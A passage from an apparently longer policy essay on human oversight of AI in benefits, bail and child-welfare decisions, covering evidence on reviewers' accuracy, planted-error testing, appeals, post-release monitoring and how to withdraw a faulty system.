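|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion reached the right answer less than a fifth of the time. On these figures, a chatbot improves overall accuracy if it is right more than about 36% of the time, but on easy questions it has to be right about 81% of the time, because caseworkers already know most of the answers. (Only four questions were easy, so the second figure is rough.)

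The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Those with a chatbot that was 96% to 100% accurate averaged 76% accuracy themselves, and would have scored higher by copying every suggestion. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy. The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so caseworkers who can consult a policy manual might do better.

Evidence from real bail hearings is similar. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, but *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, points out that the study covered only 62 judges, so that 10% was about six people. Recommendations can also sway judges. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic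 Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 40% in borderline cases.

The best evidence for human review comes from child protection. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that scores calls to its child welfare hotline from 1 to 20. A fault made the tool show some wrong scores, so *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could compare how staff treated right and wrong ones. Staff followed the wrong scores less often, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree. However, many of the errors were small, and the study was not a randomised experiment.

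*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial with a sample of 4,681 in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult a risk score. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly because the county could not lawfully let the algorithm decide.

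The social workers probably did so much better than the Italian and German professionals because they knew things the algorithm didn't. They had the caller's account of what was happening to the child, while the professionals saw the same few facts about each applicant as the AI and could add little except their own preferences. Extra information isn't enough, since bail judges can also learn things in court that an algorithm doesn't use, and most still did worse. Discussing each case as a team may also have helped the social workers. An agency can't tell from these findings which kind of reviewers it has, so it needs to test them.

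### The claim that human review is "untenable"

Reviewers also need time, and some agencies say they no longer have the staff. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called human review "untenable" in October 2026. According to Will, Rojas said "we just don't have the resources anymore" and wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back. His conditions were minimal privileges for the agents, a strong risk management framework, prior analysis of the agency's networks, and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping people in the loop because they remain responsible for the consequences.

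Rojas is right that review is expensive. At five minutes a case, checking 10,000 decisions takes about 833 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. His conditions suit the networks he helps to protect, but they would give less protection to someone claiming a benefit, because an agent with minimal privileges can still refuse a valid claim if its job is to decide claims.

An understaffed office could let the system approve claims alone and have people review only the refusals. It could also review a random sample, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (TechDispatch, 2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that sampling finds mistakes after they have taken effect and does nothing for people outside the sample. Keeping a review step that staff have no time to carry out would be the worst choice, because the office would rely on checks that aren't being done.

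### Testing reviewers with planted errors

How often reviewers agree with a system is a poor measure of how well they check it. TechDispatch cites an audit that found that in 95% of cases police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The officers may have approved the recommendations without thinking, or the tool may have been right 95% of the time.

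Planting known errors can separate these explanations. X-ray screeners already work this way. Software inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and tells the screener at once whether they spotted each one. A benefits office could do the following:

1. Collect mistakes that the system really made in testing and copy them into invented case files. An income of £9 million would be too easy to spot.
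2. Mix them with correct cases at about the real error rate. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, 100 planted errors need 1,900 correct cases around them, because reviewers who meet an error in every second file will be unusually alert.
3. Let reviewers work at their normal pace, and block the invented decisions from reaching the payment system.
4. Count the errors they correct and the correct results they overturn.

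Suppose reviewers correct 60 of the 100 planted errors, and the system makes 500 errors in 10,000 real cases. The reviewers will correct about 300 of the real errors and leave about 200. Because only 100 errors were planted, the true number left could range from about 150 to 250.

The office must also count the correct results that reviewers wrongly overturn. The system has 9,500 correct results, so even a small rate of wrong reversals can cancel the benefit of review.

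| Correct results wrongly overturned | New errors | Total errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 |
| 1% | 95 | 295 |
| 2% | 190 | 390 |
| 3.2% | about 300 | about 500 |
| 5% | 475 | 675 |

Without review, there would be 500 errors. Review therefore reduces the total only if reviewers overturn less than about 3.2% of correct results. A test with only 100 correct cases couldn't establish that. By the rule of three, a reviewer who overturned none of them could still have a true overturn rate of about 3%. This is another reason to include all 1,900.

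The totals count every error equally, though some do more harm than others. If reviewers mostly correct wrongful refusals, and the errors they introduce are mostly small overpayments, the review may be worth keeping even when the total number of errors rises. The office should report errors for and against claimants separately.

If the results are poor, the office can ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the system's, although this loses much of the time the system saves. It can also add a second reviewer who doesn't know what the first decided. If the second also caught 60% of the errors the first missed, 80 errors would remain instead of 200. The second may catch fewer, however, because reviewers can miss the same errors, just as filters do.

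Training on past failures may also help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, changed their judgements in response to advice less often than the general public did. It suggested that their training might be the reason but did not test this, and changing judgements less often is an improvement only when the advice is wrong.

Managers should tell staff that the tests happen and avoid using them to punish individuals. TechDispatch warns that organisations tend to blame the person operating a system for faults in its design. If 18 of 20 reviewers miss the same error, the screen probably hides the information they need.

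### What makes an appeal usable

The people affected will notice some errors that reviewers miss. The UK's 2025 reforms require organisations that make significant decisions solely by automated means to tell people about the decisions, let them comment and object, and let them obtain human intervention, according to the government's summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*. An agency might try to avoid these duties by adding a reviewer who approves everything. A planted-error test would give a court or regulator some evidence of whether that reviewer's involvement was meaningful.

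To appeal, people first need to know that the agency made a decision, that AI contributed to it, and how to object. If possible, the agency should tell them before it stops any payments, because someone who learns of a mistake when the rent check bounces has already been harmed.

The notice must also give reasons that a person can check. A claimant who is told only "Our system found an inconsistency" doesn't know what to dispute, but one who is told "We reduced your payment because our records show that you earned £1,900 in March" can send a payslip showing £190. Many Dutch parents never learned which document was missing, so even a well-staffed appeals office would have struggled to help them.

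The person who hears the appeal needs the power to change the result, access to the whole file, and enough job security to disagree. A call handler who can only read out the score and log a complaint doesn't meet this standard. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal, and should look at the evidence before seeing the AI's output.

Finally, the agency needs a deadline for deciding appeals. In 2017, American veterans were waiting an average of five to seven years for decisions on their disability appeals, and an estimated 7% died while waiting. A deadline works best if the agency faces a consequence for missing it. For example, it could be required to restore a stopped payment if it hasn't decided the appeal within 30 days. It would pay some people who were never entitled to the money, but it would have a strong reason to decide on time.

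Vought lets agencies adapt an existing appeals process to cover decisions made with AI, and says the process should not burden the individual unnecessarily.

### Why few appeals don't prove few errors

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 decisions are still wrong after review, of which 150 harm claimants and 50 overpay them. Nobody appeals against an overpayment. If one in ten of the people harmed appeals, the office receives 15 justified appeals. A manager who used appeals to count errors would report an error rate of 0.15%, when the true rate is 2%.

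People may fail to appeal because they don't understand the letter, can't find the payslip, fear that an appeal will bring an investigation, or assume that the computer is right. Clearer letters would probably increase appeals even if the number of errors stayed the same, so a rise in appeals can be a good sign.

To estimate the real error rate, including errors in the cases of people who never complained, the office can have experienced staff decide a random sample of closed cases again without seeing the original result. If they find 6 errors in 300 cases, the estimate is 2%, or 200 in 10,000, though the plausible range is wide, from about 70 to 430.

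Successful appeals can still help the office find other people affected by the same error. If a claimant wins because the system counted a student loan as income, the office should find everyone else whose loan was counted this way and correct their payments too. Otherwise, only people confident enough to appeal will have their payments corrected.

### Monitoring after release

US agencies must design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes to its data or the context of its use. In Allegheny County, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts about families, and the model turned those zeros into scores that looked normal. An agency can catch this kind of fault by recalculating a sample of scores from the full records every week and comparing them with the scores staff saw. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise the county for disclosing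 the fault, since such problems are common but organisations rarely admit to them.

| What to measure | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Zeros and blanks in each data field | A broken link to another database |
| Errors in a random sample of decisions | A worse model, or a new benefit rule that the system doesn't apply |
| Planted errors corrected and correct results overturned | Reviewers who are rushed or trust the system too much |
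| Error rates for each group | A change in who applies, or a new bias |
| Appeals received, appeals won and days taken | New errors, clearer letters or a shortage of appeals staff |

Samples that are too small produce frequent false alarms. Suppose the normal error rate is 2% and the office wants to know if it doubles. With 100 cases a week, the office would expect two errors, but would find four or more in about one week in seven even if nothing had changed. With 400 cases a month, it would expect eight, and would find 16 or more in less than one month in a hundred. Waiting for the larger sample reduces false alarms but delays detection of a real change. For severe harms, such as a leaked address, the office should investigate a single case at once.

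The agency should retest the system after some changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. Vought defines a "significant modification" as a change to an AI application, or to how an agency uses it, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. A new model version can qualify, so the contract should require the vendor to announce one in advance. A new threshold, a new source of income data, a change in benefit law or an extension to another group of claimants could also qualify.

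Staff cuts are easier to overlook. If the office released a system on the evidence that reviewers correct 60% of its errors, and then loses half of those reviewers, that evidence no longer applies, even though the software hasn't changed. The office should repeat the planted-error test at the new workload, and the official who accepted the risk should sign again or withdraw the system.

Not every edit needs the full set of tests. For a small change, such as one sentence in a chatbot's instructions, the office could rerun a fixed set of a few hundred questions overnight and run further tests only if the results change.

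### Withdrawing a system without cutting off the service

A US agency must "safely discontinue" its use of a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices. For a benefits system, safety depends mainly on what replaces it. As with the fail-safe for agents, payments should continue while staff take over the undecided cases. If the system decides 10,000 cases a year, or about 40 every working day, and a person needs half an hour for each, the office needs about three full-time staff who know the rules. An office that dismissed those people when it bought the system can't withdraw it without building up a backlog, so managers may keep a faulty system running because the alternative looks worse.

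Going back to the previous version of the model is quicker, if the vendor still offers it and it doesn't have the same fault. A page of links and a staffed phone line may be enough to replace an information chatbot for a few weeks.

Switching the system off doesn't help people it has already harmed. The office should use its logs to list every decision the faulty version influenced and correct any that were wrong without waiting for appeals, starting with those that stopped or reduced a payment. It therefore has to keep the logs and the old model after it ends the contract, at least until it has finished the corrections and the appeal deadline has passed.

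A rehearsal is the simplest way to find out whether the plan works. Once or twice a year, the office could switch the system off for a day, process that day's claims by hand, and count how many are still waiting in the evening.
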